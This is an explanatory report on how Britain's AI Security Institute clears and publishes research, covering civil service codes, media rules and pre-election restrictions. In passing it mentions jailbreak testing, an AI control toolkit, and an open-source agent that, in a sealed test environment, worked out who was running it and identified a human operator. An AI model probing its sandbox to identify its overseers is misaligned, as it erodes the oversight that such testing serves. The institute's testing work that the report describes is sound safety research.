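# Publication norms and open-source tool releases by government AI safety institutes

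## What are government AI safety institutes, and what do they publish?

A government AI safety institute is a public body whose technical staff study and test the most advanced AI models, so that ministers and officials do not have to rely on developers' claims about what those models can do. Britain launched the first in November 2023. The United States, Canada and Australia now have their own. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, has been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

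The institutes hire much of their technical staff from machine learning, where researchers routinely put papers and code online, and employ them under rules that governments wrote for officials. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has the longest public record of how these publishing habits and government rules work together.

### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Sunak government set up in 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the Taskforce's chair that June, the department had one AI researcher, who was advising the Secretary of State on policy. The government then turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and launched it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By May 2024, Hogarth writes in the AI Security Institute's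 *Fourth progress report* (2024), there were more than 30 AI researchers.

DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, presented to Parliament, gives the reasons for having such a body. Few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, most of that work happened inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require sensitive national security knowledge that only governments hold. DSIT gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information among companies, governments, academics and the public.

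DSIT did not make the institute a regulator. AISI would not certify any system as "safe" and would have no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. It cannot order developers to do anything, so its influence depends on what it tells people and whom it tells. DSIT promised that the institute would "make its work available to the world", but said it would share its findings "appropriately", and with other countries only where it could do so safely and securely.

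The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, by then Secretary of State, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government announced both the new name and a new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

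A larger change came in July 2026, when the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, split DSIT's functions among other departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet places AISI in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. GOV.UK also lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office, but in October the institute's own home page still described it as a directorate of DSIT.

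The move matters less for publication than it might seem, because AISI went from one ministry to another. A directorate is a division of a department and has no separate legal existence. Its direct employees are civil servants. They answer through their managers to a minister, who answers to Parliament for what they do.

An arm's-length body, by contrast, receives government funding but runs at some distance from ministers, often under its own board. The July 2026 reorganisation also created one of these, a OneGov Delivery Agency to manage services such as recruitment and pensions "at arm's length". AISI has a chair and an advisory board that has included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, but the board does not govern AISI.

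Staff numbers have grown considerably under this arrangement. By mid-2026, the AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

### What AISI tests

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In the simplest kind, researchers ask a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. In others, they give the model tools and a long task. In one exercise from early 2026, AISI measured how well seven language models could carry out extended attacks on two custom-built "cyber ranges", which are practice networks for simulated attacks. Researchers test safeguards by looking for "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. AISI published its first results in May 2024 and found that even basic jailbreaks worked on the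 publicly available models it tested.

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its release, using access that the developer grants. AISI had begun this testing by February 2024. It can give governments early warning, but it depends on developers' cooperation, and AISI has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. A developer that shares an unreleased model has an interest in what AISI then publishes about it.

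### Two publishing cultures

Machine learning researchers typically post a paper on a public server before any journal has reviewed it, often with the code, and name everyone who did the work. They publish quickly because results about this year's models are soon outdated, and they name everyone because future employers will read each researcher's list of papers.

When civil servants write a report for their department, it usually carries the department's or the minister's name instead of theirs, and the minister defends it in Parliament. If an official publishes a view independently, readers may take it for the government's. This is one reason officials need clearance, which is formal approval to publish or speak in an official capacity.

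The AI Security Institute (AISI) seeks researchers who publish academically. Its *Misuse Red Team* advert of September 2026, for a post on the team that attacks the safeguards of leading models, listed a "demonstrated track record of peer-reviewed publications in top-tier ML conferences or journals" among the desired experience. The advert offered "Opportunities to publish and collaborate externally" and freedom to pursue research "without product pressure", in contrast to the AI companies that compete for the same people. It also included the Civil Service Code, which sets standards of behaviour for officials, and a pre-employment security check.

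The top salary on offer at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is £145,000, of which roughly half is base pay and the rest a "technical allowance". AISI's careers page attributes the split to civil service terminology and, like the job advert, offers opportunities to publish. This is weaker than a right to publish, and AISI doesn't explain in either place who decides whether a particular paper may appear. The advert lists AI companies, key UK officials and other governments as the team's first readers.

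Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, has described the move from one culture to the other twice, when he joined AISI and when he left. He started there in April 2024. That October, he told prospective recruits in *Why I joined AISI* that he was now doing "technical work motivated by policy", to inform governments about risks and help society coordinate on reducing them. He praised the mixture of civil servants, policy staff and machine learning researchers, and did not mention publication or approval. The essay ran on AISI's site and ended with an invitation to apply, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that there was no friction.

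Irving's later account, *Reflections on AISI* (2026), is more useful. In this farewell essay on his personal website, he wrote that he had expected to set research aside to advise policymakers, but had found far more room for independent research than he expected. He thought some of AISI's work was good because AISI sat inside the government, and some because it was "an independent research org full of talented people". He also acknowledged "government friction", but thought it had in many ways eased over time because teams that use their freedom to produce results tend to get more of it. Irving still held an advisory role and was encouraging people to apply, so he was not a neutral source. He gave no example of the friction and did not link it to publishing in particular. If he is right about why it eased, some of the freedom AISI's researchers have depends on the goodwill of colleagues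 and superiors, which is easier to withdraw than a written rule.

### What AISI puts out

The institute's public output falls into several kinds, and they lean towards one culture or the other.

**Research papers** are closest to ordinary academic work. On 4 December 2025, AISI announced that its large study of how conversational AI persuades people had appeared in *Science*. Its researchers were also due to present ten papers at NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main conferences (AI Security Institute, *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025*, 2025).

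**Blog posts** are quicker and less formal, and include summaries of papers, partnership announcements and small experiments. On 20 April 2026, AISI described in a post how it had put an open-source AI agent, OpenClaw, inside a sealed test environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

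**Evaluation reports** give test results for particular models. AISI and its American counterpart published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December 2024. Such reports were rare at first. Only three entries on AISI's blog listing from 2024 and 2025 name the tested models in the title or summary. Six entries from the first ten months of 2026 name a model that AISI tested or investigated. These models include Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.

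AISI's **software** releases began with Inspect, a framework for writing and running evaluations. AISI made it open source in spring 2024, so anyone may use, change and redistribute the code. Later tools include ControlArena, released on 22 October 2025, a library for experiments on "AI control", meaning ways to keep a system in check even if it is working against its operators.

**Official reports** are publicised like other government announcements. The main example is the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of 18 December 2025, which pooled two years of test results. It lists dozens of individual contributors, as a research paper would, but the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, credits the country: "For the first time, the UK has set out a clear, evidence-based view". An accompanying UK government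 factsheet presented the findings alongside official policy on regulation and national security.

When the AI Security Institute introduced the trends report, it said it had evaluated more than 30 models since November 2023 and had previously shared its results mainly "within government channels and with AI companies". The public therefore saw only the smaller part of its testing during its first two years.

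One recent document doesn't fit neatly into any of these kinds. In the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, while stressing their uncertainty. Such advice from officials to the head of government normally stays private, but the Prime Minister's Office (2026) published the letter on 30 November, and AISI posted it on its blog the same day. Burnham also quoted it to a parliamentary committee that day while arguing for an international agreement on AI, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The government has also published news about AISI's staff. When Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, moved to a part-time role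 in September, the Cabinet Office announced it in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), which included tributes from the Prime Minister and the AI minister.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) listed 97 posts on its blog in late November 2026, which gives a rough measure of how much it publishes. Some posts are undated, but their position among dated posts makes the year clear. AISI files some posts under "Organisation", which covers topics such as partnerships, grants and progress reports.

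| Year | Posts | Filed under "Organisation" |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (from 5 February) | 23 | 17 |
| 2025 | 33 | 9 |
| 2026 (to 26 October) | 41 | 9 |

The letter to Burnham brings the number of posts in 2026 to 42. The total has risen each year, and the share of institutional news has fallen sharply, though AISI's categories exaggerate the fall because in 2024 it filed two pre-deployment evaluations and the release of Inspect under "Organisation". Posts have grown more slowly than staff: the yearly number almost doubled between 2024 and 2026, while technical staff more than tripled between May 2024 and mid-2026. Only twelve of the 97 posts came after the move to the Cabinet Office, so there is little evidence yet of whether the new department handles publication differently.

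The listing may well be incomplete. It starts with AISI's third progress report, so the first two are missing, and the trends report has a separate page on the site. A single post can cover a lot of work, as the one on the ten NeurIPS papers does. AISI can also remove or redate entries, so these figures are a count of what it displayed in November 2026 and only an approximate history of what it published.

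## Who has to approve what an institute researcher publishes or says?

British civil servants, including those at AISI, need permission to publish anything that draws on their official work. It is much less clear who has to give that permission. A minister has to authorise contact with journalists, unless the minister has delegated the decision. A research paper needs approval from the department, which could mean its most senior official or the researcher's own manager.

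The rules are spread across two general codes, guidance for government communicators, a protocol for social researchers and some unpublished instructions on public speaking. Their drafters had ordinary officials in mind, so applying them to a paper on jailbreaks takes some interpretation.

### The two codes

The Civil Service Code is a short document that sets out four values (integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality) and the behaviour that officials owe under each. Departments must write it into their staff's conditions of service. Its most direct rule on publicity is that civil servants must have ministerial authorisation for any contact with the media. Georgia Gould, then a Cabinet Office minister, restated this rule on 3 June 2025 in an answer reproduced in *Civil Servants* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions.

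Departments normally handle possible breaches of the Code themselves, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. Officials who believe someone has asked them to break it can complain inside the department and then appeal to the independent Civil Service Commission. That route would help a researcher whose manager wanted a result misreported, but it would be much less use if the manager had only turned down a paper, because the rules let departments do that.

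The *Civil Service Management Code* (2016) matters more for publishing. Its authority comes from the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, and it is addressed mainly to departments, which must turn its requirements into rules for their own staff. The detailed procedure for an AISI researcher should therefore be in a departmental handbook, which was DSIT's until July 2026 and has presumably been the Cabinet Office's since then. The November 2016 text is still current. GOV.UK's page for the code, *civil servants terms and conditions* (2013), was last changed in January 2026 and still lists that version. Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026) records that a minister cited both codes in April 2026 when asked whether the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, had permission to speak to the press.

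Under section 4.2 of the Management Code, civil servants should be prepared to release official information that the government does not hold in confidence, in line with policy and their department's instructions. They need authorisation to disclose what colleagues in government or outsiders have told them in confidence. For AISI, those outsiders include the companies whose unreleased models it tests. The duty of confidentiality continues after an official leaves.

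Paragraph 4.2.4 requires civil servants to get their department's approval before making any public statement that might disclose official information or "draw upon experience gained in their official capacity". They must also "clear in advance material for publication, broadcasts or other public discussion" if it draws on such information or experience.

The word "experience" makes this much broader than a secrecy rule. An essay on designing good evaluations could contain nothing confidential and still need clearance, because the advice came from the researcher's job. A paper reporting AISI's own test results plainly needs clearance, as does any blog post, talk or X thread about it. The rule does not cover work unrelated to the job, such as a paper on chess endgames written at weekends.

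Section 4.2 has no separate track for scientific research, sets no deadline for the department's answer, and lists no grounds for refusal. These gaps matter a good deal to researchers who work to fixed conference deadlines and whose results become outdated within months, but hardly at all to most officials, who rarely publish.

A change of wording may have made the rule less burdensome. *Civil Servants Speaking Out*, part of an online commentary on the relationship between officials and ministers, quotes an older version that required "prior specific approval". The 2016 text requires only "prior approval", which a department could more easily read as allowing it to approve a whole category of activity at once, such as talks about papers it has already cleared.

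The same section bars officials acting in their official capacity from taking part in surveys or research projects about political or policy opinions, even anonymously. Academics often survey AI researchers about the field's risks and how governments should respond. An AISI researcher who answered the policy questions as a member of AISI would seem to break this rule.

The Crown holds the copyright in whatever civil servants write as part of their duties, and they need approval from the head of their department before arranging for a private publisher to issue it. The Management Code exempts material for "learned journals or in the proceedings of conferences or seminars". A paper for NeurIPS therefore doesn't need the department head's approval of the publishing arrangement, but it still needs ordinary clearance under paragraph 4.2.4.

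### The 2015 rule on talking to journalists

*Civil Servants Speaking Out* says that for many years a knowledgeable official could talk to a reporter if a manager and a press officer agreed beforehand. The press officer often joined the conversation. On 16 March 2015, seven weeks before a general election, the coalition government changed both codes to involve ministers in the decision.

Under the new wording of the Management Code, the relevant minister should authorise all media contact in advance "unless a specific delegation or dispensation has been agreed". A delegation can cover "blocks of posts or areas of activities", so a minister could let AISI's team leaders discuss published papers with reporters without asking each time. Without a delegation or dispensation, a researcher needs a minister's agreement before replying to a newspaper's email in an official capacity.

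The civil service unions objected at once. Dave Penman, leader of the senior officials' union, the FDA, called the change "unnecessary, unworkable and unjustified" (Aston, 2015, *Change to Whitehall media rules prompts attack on Francis Maude by unions*). Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister responsible, replied that officials already needed permission to disclose official information and that the new text only made this clear. Downing Street defended the change the next day (Foster, 2015, *'There’s a reason why departments have press officers'*).

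Scientists had a more practical complaint, that they could not get a minister's approval before a reporter's deadline. The Science Media Centre, which puts journalists in touch with researchers, made this argument in its *letter to Francis Maude regarding changes to the Civil Service Code* (2015), sent on 27 March jointly with the Association of British Science Writers and Stempra, a network of science press officers. The signatories argued that scientists would therefore drop out of coverage of subjects they knew well, such as fracking or genetically modified crops, and the public would be worse informed. They said a similar change in Canada had already had this effect. They accepted the usual restrictions before elections and the ban on party politics.

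In the letter, they also cited the code of practice for scientific advisory committees, under which independent advisers may publish their research, speak to the media and publicly disagree with government policy. They acknowledged that this code covers outside advisers, and asked the government to apply the same principle to scientists it employs.

Maude answered a month later that he did not expect the rule to harm government scientists' dealings with the media. Each Secretary of State would decide how to apply it and which activities to exempt. A Cabinet Office spokesperson had already said that departments could apply for exemptions, according to Chemistry World's *Civil service code changes mean government employees need ministerial permission to speak*.

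Maude's reply also said that the Civil Service Code did not bind staff of non-departmental public bodies, such as the research councils, because they answered to their own boards. If those bodies adopted a similar rule, their boards would give the authorisation. AISI has never been a non-departmental public body, so its researchers' requests go to a minister or to someone acting with a minister's authority.

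Maude was right that officials already needed clearance, but the change was more than a clarification because it moved the default decision from managers and press officers to ministers. *Civil Servants Speaking Out* recounts that about two weeks later the government offered the FDA consultation and probable redrafting after the election. The government also made clear that the rule covered only contact "in an official capacity". By then, Maude was consulting on two additions to the Civil Service Code, one on openness with Parliament and the public and the other confirming whistleblowers' rights.

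The 2016 Management Code still requires a minister's authorisation and allows that authorisation to be delegated, with no general exemption for scientists. Scientists received an assurance about how ministers would use the rule, but that assurance depends on each department's minister. For AISI's researchers, whether authority has been delegated, and how far, therefore matters more than the rule's wording.

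### Social media and social research

The Government Communication Service, the professional body for government press officers and campaign staff, publishes guidance on "propriety", the proper way to present government policy. AISI's researchers are not its main audience, but its section on social media applies to civil servants generally. Under that section, posting online counts in the same way as speaking in public or writing for publication, even on a personal account, so the clearance rule still applies when researchers post AISI's findings on their own accounts.

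The guidance allows named officials to run work-related accounts, particularly if they have a public profile. They may not use these accounts to discuss confidential matters, announce policy before Parliament hears of it, or post links that seem to give a company undue endorsement. The last rule could prohibit a friendly post about a developer's new model. The same checklist discourages personal comments, which make up much of what machine learning researchers post on X.

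Charts, tables and images containing statistics need "enhanced clearance", if necessary from the director of communications or the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official. The wording covers "any charts", which would include a graph of jailbreak success rates, and researchers usually announce machine learning results with a graph. The rule was probably not written with such graphs in mind, because the passage is mainly about statistics that show the effects of government policy.

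By contrast, the Government Social Research Publication Protocol starts from the presumption that departments will promptly publish the research that government social researchers carry out or commission, such as surveys, interviews and studies of whether a policy worked. Most of AISI's output falls outside that description because it studies models. AISI's research on how chatbots persuade people comes closest because its subjects were human. Neither of the general codes contains a comparable presumption for machine learning papers. The nearest equivalent is the Management Code's expectation that officials will be ready to release information that is not confidential.

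Taken on their wording, the rules reach the four most common kinds of output as follows.

| | Department's clearance | Minister's authorisation | Communication guidance | Social research protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning paper | Yes | Only for talking to journalists about it | Mainly for publicity around it | Only if it is social research |
| Post on AISI's blog | Yes | Only for talking to journalists about it | Yes | Only if it reports social research |
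| Conference talk | Yes | For interviews, and possibly if journalists attend | General principles only | No |
| Personal social media post | If it draws on official work | If it involves official contact with journalists | Yes | No |

### The 2025 guidance on speaking in public

New internal guidance on who could speak for the government has made conference talks more complicated. In June 2025, Hannah White, director of the Institute for Government, and Alex Thomas, who runs its work on the civil service, reported in *The government should not ban public servants from speaking in public* that the Prime Minister's communications team had barred officials from events that included questions and answers or where organisers expected journalists. They agreed that ministers should be the government's main public voice, but thought the guidance went much further by making them the only one.

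White and Thomas argued against the ban partly because ministers cannot attend every specialist event and officials often know the detail better. They also argued that officials learn from the questions they get, and that the government had not identified a problem for the ban to solve, since senior officials rarely spoke out of line at public events. They acknowledged that their own institute had an interest because it hosts such discussions.

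Read literally, the ban would have stopped AISI's researchers from giving ordinary conference talks, which nearly always end with questions. It applied to mid-ranking and senior officials, according to *New rules on officials speaking in public will have 'chilling effect'* (Markson, 2025). Critics included the Science Media Centre and the Campaign for Science and Engineering (Chaytor, 2025, *Good policymaking requires open dialogue*). In July a group including Alastair Campbell, Tony Blair's former communications director, sent a letter to The Times asking ministers to withdraw the guidance, according to *Former top civil servants sign letter urging ministers to withdraw guidance* (Civil Service World).

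Ministers described the guidance more narrowly. Westminster Brief's *NHS, Armed Forces and Civil Service Staff* reproduces a Lords exchange on 2 July in which a minister said that the only guidance on what had to go on the Downing Street "grid", the central timetable for announcements, concerned the media. The next day Gould told MPs, in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament, that the government was approving public activity case by case, as it had for several years. She said that "informal, internal guidance" helped with these decisions and that there were no plans to publish it. Without the text, outsiders could not check the critics' or the ministers' descriptions of it.

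White wrote to the government in July, and Nick Thomas-Symonds, the minister for the Cabinet Office, replied on 14 October. The Institute for Government's *An exchange of letters between the IfG and the government* summarises his reply. He said the government had clarified the guidance and that officials could take part in events for people in their sector. Officials might need further approvals if the media were likely to attend, depending on the department's judgement.

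More usefully for AISI, the Cabinet Secretary had already confirmed that "scientific and medical experts" could continue public and media engagements (Markson, 2025, *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public*). AISI's researchers seem to qualify, although the phrase more readily suggests epidemiologists and chief scientific advisers. The institute's researchers were due to present ten papers at NeurIPS less than two months after Thomas-Symonds's letter, so the guidance evidently did not stop them attending large conferences. White and Thomas called his answer "an encouraging return to common sense" but thought parts of government were still too defensive.

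The government then began rewriting the guidance and disclosed very little about it. On 3 February 2026, Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, who speaks for the Cabinet Office in the Lords, said there were no plans to publish it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2026). The questioner had pointed out that the Ministry of Defence publishes its own equivalent. Later that month, an MP asked when the government had revised the guidance since July 2024, and Thomas-Symonds replied only that it reviewed guidance regularly (Parallel Parliament). On 10 March, Anderson said that early release would discourage officials from giving frank advice on the new version (Parallel Parliament).

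Thomas-Symonds told MPs on 18 March that the work would finish "in due course" and that he would then decide whether to publish the result (Parallel Parliament). In April, Anderson would not give even the date of the latest version, because it might show "the stage and direction" of the work (Parallel Parliament). When Baroness Finn asked on 23 June when the formal guidance would appear, Anderson promised to write to her (Westminster Brief, *Social Media*, 2026).

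The guidance, as clarified in October 2025, was therefore probably still in use in June 2026. After that clarification, Antonia Romeo replaced Chris Wormald as Cabinet Secretary in February, as *Civil Service Reform 28* recounts, and Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister in July. It is unclear whether the new government has kept the guidance, finished the rewrite or dropped it. The two codes would apply to AISI in any case.

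### From draft to arXiv

Suppose three AISI researchers and a university colleague find a new way to jailbreak two publicly available models. They want to submit a paper on it to a conference and post it on arXiv, the public server where machine learning researchers share new work. The general rules determine some of what happens next, and the rest is inference about how AISI probably applies them.

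1. **Writing the draft.** The AISI authors must leave out anything that the government or a company shared in confidence, unless they have authorisation to include it (documented). A colleague probably checks for this, and for details that would make the attack too easy to copy (inferred). The university author is not a civil servant and has no duties under the two codes, but cannot clear the AISI authors' material for them (inferred).

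2. **Getting clearance.** The department must approve the paper before the authors publish it (documented). Somebody inside AISI, such as a research director, probably makes most of these decisions with the department's authority, and refers awkward cases upwards (inferred). The codes do not require a minister to approve a paper. Given how much AISI publishes, it would also be surprising if senior officials outside it read everything closely. Irving's account of having more room for independent research than expected fits a fairly light process, though it is not direct evidence of one.

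3. **Submitting to the conference.** Reviewers work outside government, and the Management Code forbids "premature disclosure" as well as improper disclosure (documented). The safest course is therefore to get clearance before submission, months before the paper formally appears (inferred). As the Code sets no time limit for the department's decision, a slow answer could cost the authors that year's conference.

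4. **Posting on arXiv.** The Crown owns the copyright in what the AISI authors wrote, and the exemption for journals and conference proceedings means they need no separate approval from the head of the department for the conference version (documented). The exemption does not mention preprint servers. AISI probably treats arXiv in the same way or has a general permission to use it (inferred). When departments license their own material, they must keep the copyright and grant only non-exclusive rights (documented). arXiv's standard licence is compatible with that, since it leaves ownership with the copyright holder.

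5. **Announcing the paper.** A post on AISI's blog is an official communication and needs clearance, as does a thread on an author's own account (documented). The most efficient arrangement would be to approve the paper, the post and the main graph together (inferred). If AISI wants press coverage, its communications staff probably have to find a place for the announcement in the Downing Street grid (inferred).

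6. **Answering a reporter.** A researcher who wants to discuss the paper with a journalist in an official capacity needs a minister's authorisation or a delegation that covers the conversation (documented). A press officer probably handles the request and may well sit in on the interview (inferred).

7. **Replying to reviewers.** Many machine learning conferences give authors only a week or two to answer criticism, sometimes on a public web page, and authors often run new experiments to do it. New results from official work count as material for "public discussion" and need clearance (documented). Requiring a fresh decision for every reply would be close to unworkable, so the original approval probably extends to routine answers, with another check if the new results change the paper's conclusions (inferred).

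## What happens to publication before an election?

Before a UK general election, AISI's researchers face a test beyond ordinary clearance of whether publishing then could help a political party, or seem to. Ministers stay in office and control their departments during a campaign, so without limits they could use official announcements and publicly paid staff to support their own side. The restrictions are meant to prevent this and protect the civil service's impartiality, according to the Institute for Government's *Restrictions on government activity during an election campaign*. Officials now call these weeks the "period of sensitivity", though many scientists still say "purdah".

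The restrictions on ministers are a matter of convention, but those on officials follow from their duties under the Civil Service Code, so a researcher who ignored them could be disciplined.

### The 2024 general election

Rishi Sunak called the election on 22 May 2024. The Cabinet Office published its *General Election Guidance 2024* the next day, and the guidance applied from 25 May until the vote on 4 July. It covered arm's-length bodies as well as departments, so AISI would have faced restrictions even if it had been outside DSIT.

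Officials had to avoid anything that could raise doubts about their impartiality or compete with the campaign for public attention. The Cabinet Office warned that even completely impartial material might attract criticism "when feelings are running high". A careful and accurate paper could therefore still draw criticism if it came out during the campaign.

Departments could normally keep issuing routine factual publications, such as health and safety advice. They had to decide each case with their head of communications, considering the subject and intended audience. They had to take a similar approach to blogs and social media, and blogs that commented on government policy had to stop. Officials could leave existing material online and correct it, but could not draw further attention to it. AISI could therefore keep its May 2024 test results on its website, but a new thread promoting them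 would have broken the rules.

Officials also had to decline invitations to events where someone might ask them about future policy or public controversies. This would have been awkward for AISI's staff because Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful AI models.

The rules for statistics were stricter. Departments could continue regular releases if they had already announced the exact day. Other releases required exceptional circumstances and the approval of the National Statistician, who heads the UK Statistics Authority. Officials had to limit their commentary to basic factual clarification. They also had to postpone or abandon one-off surveys and other research that might cause controversy or relate to an election issue. The Cabinet Office extended these principles to social research and "other government analytical services", a phrase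 it did not define.

### Do AI evaluations count as "analytical services"?

If the restrictions on unscheduled releases apply to AISI's test results, it can publish very few of them during a general election campaign. Its evaluations often follow developers' release schedules, so it can seldom announce a publication date weeks ahead, and nearly every report would count as unscheduled. If the restrictions don't apply, the head of communications judges each report by its subject and audience, and a technical report for specialists has a reasonable chance of being published.

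There is a fair case for applying pre-election limits on publication to evaluations. They are analysis that officials carry out with public money, largely to inform ministers. The results are often numbers that a newspaper could report as the government's verdict on a company. Officials also choose when to release the results, and the timing can look political, as it can with unscheduled statistics.

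On the other hand, the phrase comes from guidance on statistics, and Whitehall's established analytical professions are groups such as statisticians, economists, social researchers and operational researchers (who use mathematical models to plan services). The Cabinet Office told officials with doubts about analytical services to ask their head of profession or a departmental lead. AI evaluation has no obvious head of profession, and the National Statistician would be an odd choice to decide whether a paper on jailbreaks could be published.

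Most of AISI's model tests therefore probably fall under the case-by-case rule, while the stricter rules would apply to its research on people. The guidance does not mention preprints, conference papers or open-source software, so officials have to work from the general principles. A cautious department could hold everything back for six weeks, since a short delay is usually less trouble than a row during a campaign.

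### The 2017 dispute over scientists

Scientists complained about this kind of caution during the 2017 general election. On 18 May, three weeks before the vote, 12 organisations told Sir Jeremy Heywood, the Cabinet Secretary, that they could not remember an election in which the restrictions had affected scientists' daily work so much (Science Media Centre, *letter to Sir Jeremy Heywood asking for clarification of purdah rules*, 2017). Researchers had declined to comment on a new climate study, and scientists at public agencies were nervous about discussing a drought. Some university researchers felt unable to talk about the government's draft air quality plan because they sat on an independent advisory committee.

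The signatories asked Heywood to confirm that university scientists were free to speak. They also wanted scientists in non-departmental public bodies, such as research council institutes, to be able to comment on new research and answer journalists' questions about science news.

Heywood (2017) replied the next day and agreed about the universities. He wrote that the principles "have never been about restricting commentary from independent academics", and that researchers with research council funding could comment under their university affiliation. But he maintained that staff of public bodies should not comment on politically controversial matters or volunteer contributions to debates on high-profile issues. He also rejected a wider review.

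After the reply, Venki Ramakrishnan, writing as president of the Royal Society in *Letter to Sir Jeremy Heywood* (2017), said there still seemed to be problems with how officials were applying the restrictions. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told The Independent that individual departments were responsible for applying them.

Catherine Haddon of the Institute for Government described a related dispute over NHS finances. NHS Improvement, which oversaw hospital trusts, had held back figures because it had not set a publication date before the election was called. Haddon argued that the delay itself made the figures a political issue. AISI could face the same objection if it delayed a worrying result about a widely used model and people later found out.

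Neither request in the 2017 letter would have helped AISI's researchers, because the signatories accepted that civil servants should stay out of the media to leave room for the campaign. If AISI staff write a paper with a university researcher, that researcher can discuss it with reporters during a campaign, but the AISI staff may have to decline.

The rules are less clear for people who hold posts at both the institute and a university. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute's research directors included Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal, both Oxford academics. By Heywood's reasoning, they could have discussed their university research under Oxford's name, but probably not the institute's results.

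The Cabinet Office later clarified the rules for academics. Fiona Fox (2024), in *pre election period*, recalls that the Science Media Centre and others discussed the problem with Sue Gray, who was then in charge of the guidance. Gray agreed that the restrictions were never meant to cover academics' day-to-day work, and worried that some people were writing "guidance on guidance" that went too far. From 2018, the Cabinet Office stated in the guidance that the principles were not about restricting independent sources such as academics.

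Fox, who runs the Science Media Centre, sent scientists and press officers a reminder of this on 23 May 2024 and promised to check that the change would survive. The sentence was in that month's local election guidance but not in the general election guidance, which gave no explicit assurance that university academics could speak. They were still free to do so, because the guidance was addressed to civil servants and public bodies.

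Some researchers outside the civil service used that freedom. On 29 May, four days after the restrictions began, the Alan Turing Institute, a research charity, warned about deepfakes and other AI threats to the election, as reported in Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024). AISI could hardly have published the same warning that week, because it would have been new, topical and about the election itself.

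### Lighter rules in 2025 and 2026

Elections to councils and to the Scottish and Welsh parliaments do not decide who governs the UK, so ministers carry on as usual and departments mainly have to be careful about announcements that could affect the contests. In *May 2025 Elections*, the Cabinet Office asked for extra care with communications about local issues. In *May 2026 Elections* (2026), it extended this to devolved matters, which the Scottish and Welsh governments control.

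| | General election, 4 July 2024 | English local elections, 1 May 2025 | Scottish, Welsh and English local elections, 7 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care required from | 25 May | 10 April | 26 March (Scotland), 8 April (Wales), 16 April (England) |
| Main concern | Partisanship and competition with the campaign | Local issues | Devolved and local issues |
| Unscheduled statistics | Only in exceptional circumstances | Usual codes apply | Usual codes apply |
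| "Other government analytical services" | Same rules as statistics | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Posts on AISI's blog | None | One or two | At least six from 16 April |

A test of whether a model can break into a computer network has no obvious connection with a council election, so these rules should rarely delay AISI's research. Grants are more sensitive, because departments have to consider the timing of contentious spending that could affect an election. AISI announced 20 grants for research on making society more resilient to AI on 3 April 2025, a week before the period of special care began. The timing may have been deliberate or a coincidence.

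### AISI's record

AISI's *Blog* lists no posts between 20 May and 23 August 2024, a gap of 95 days. The next-longest clear gap was 48 days, over the winter of 2024–25. By contrast, AISI published at least six posts between 16 April and 7 May 2026, about twice its average rate for that year. These included an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, two days before polling day, an announcement of a partnership with Microsoft.

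The rules would produce this pattern, with no posts under the strict version and normal posting under the light one. The dates of the 2024 gap fit less well. Only about 40 of the 95 days fell between the start of the restrictions and the vote, and another 50 came after it. AISI had published eight posts in the 15 weeks up to 20 May. At that rate, it would have published about three during the restricted weeks and nearly four between the vote and 23 August. The lack of posts after the election, when the restrictions had ended, is therefore at least as surprising as the lack of posts before it.

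The gap has several other possible explanations. AISI had just published a great deal ahead of the AI summit in Seoul. On 20 May it launched a new website and published its fourth progress report and what it called its first technical blog post. It had only about 30 technical researchers, who may have had little else ready. Most of its earlier posts were about partnerships, progress and plans. These often depend on ministers, who changed in July when Labour took office. August is also a quiet month in Whitehall.

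The summer of 2026 gives some support to these explanations. There was no general election, but the Prime Minister changed in July and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. AISI's listing has only two entries between 23 July and 28 September. The comparison with a pre-election period is imperfect, because one of those entries reports a serious incident in AISI's own testing, and the incident may have taken up much of its staff's time.

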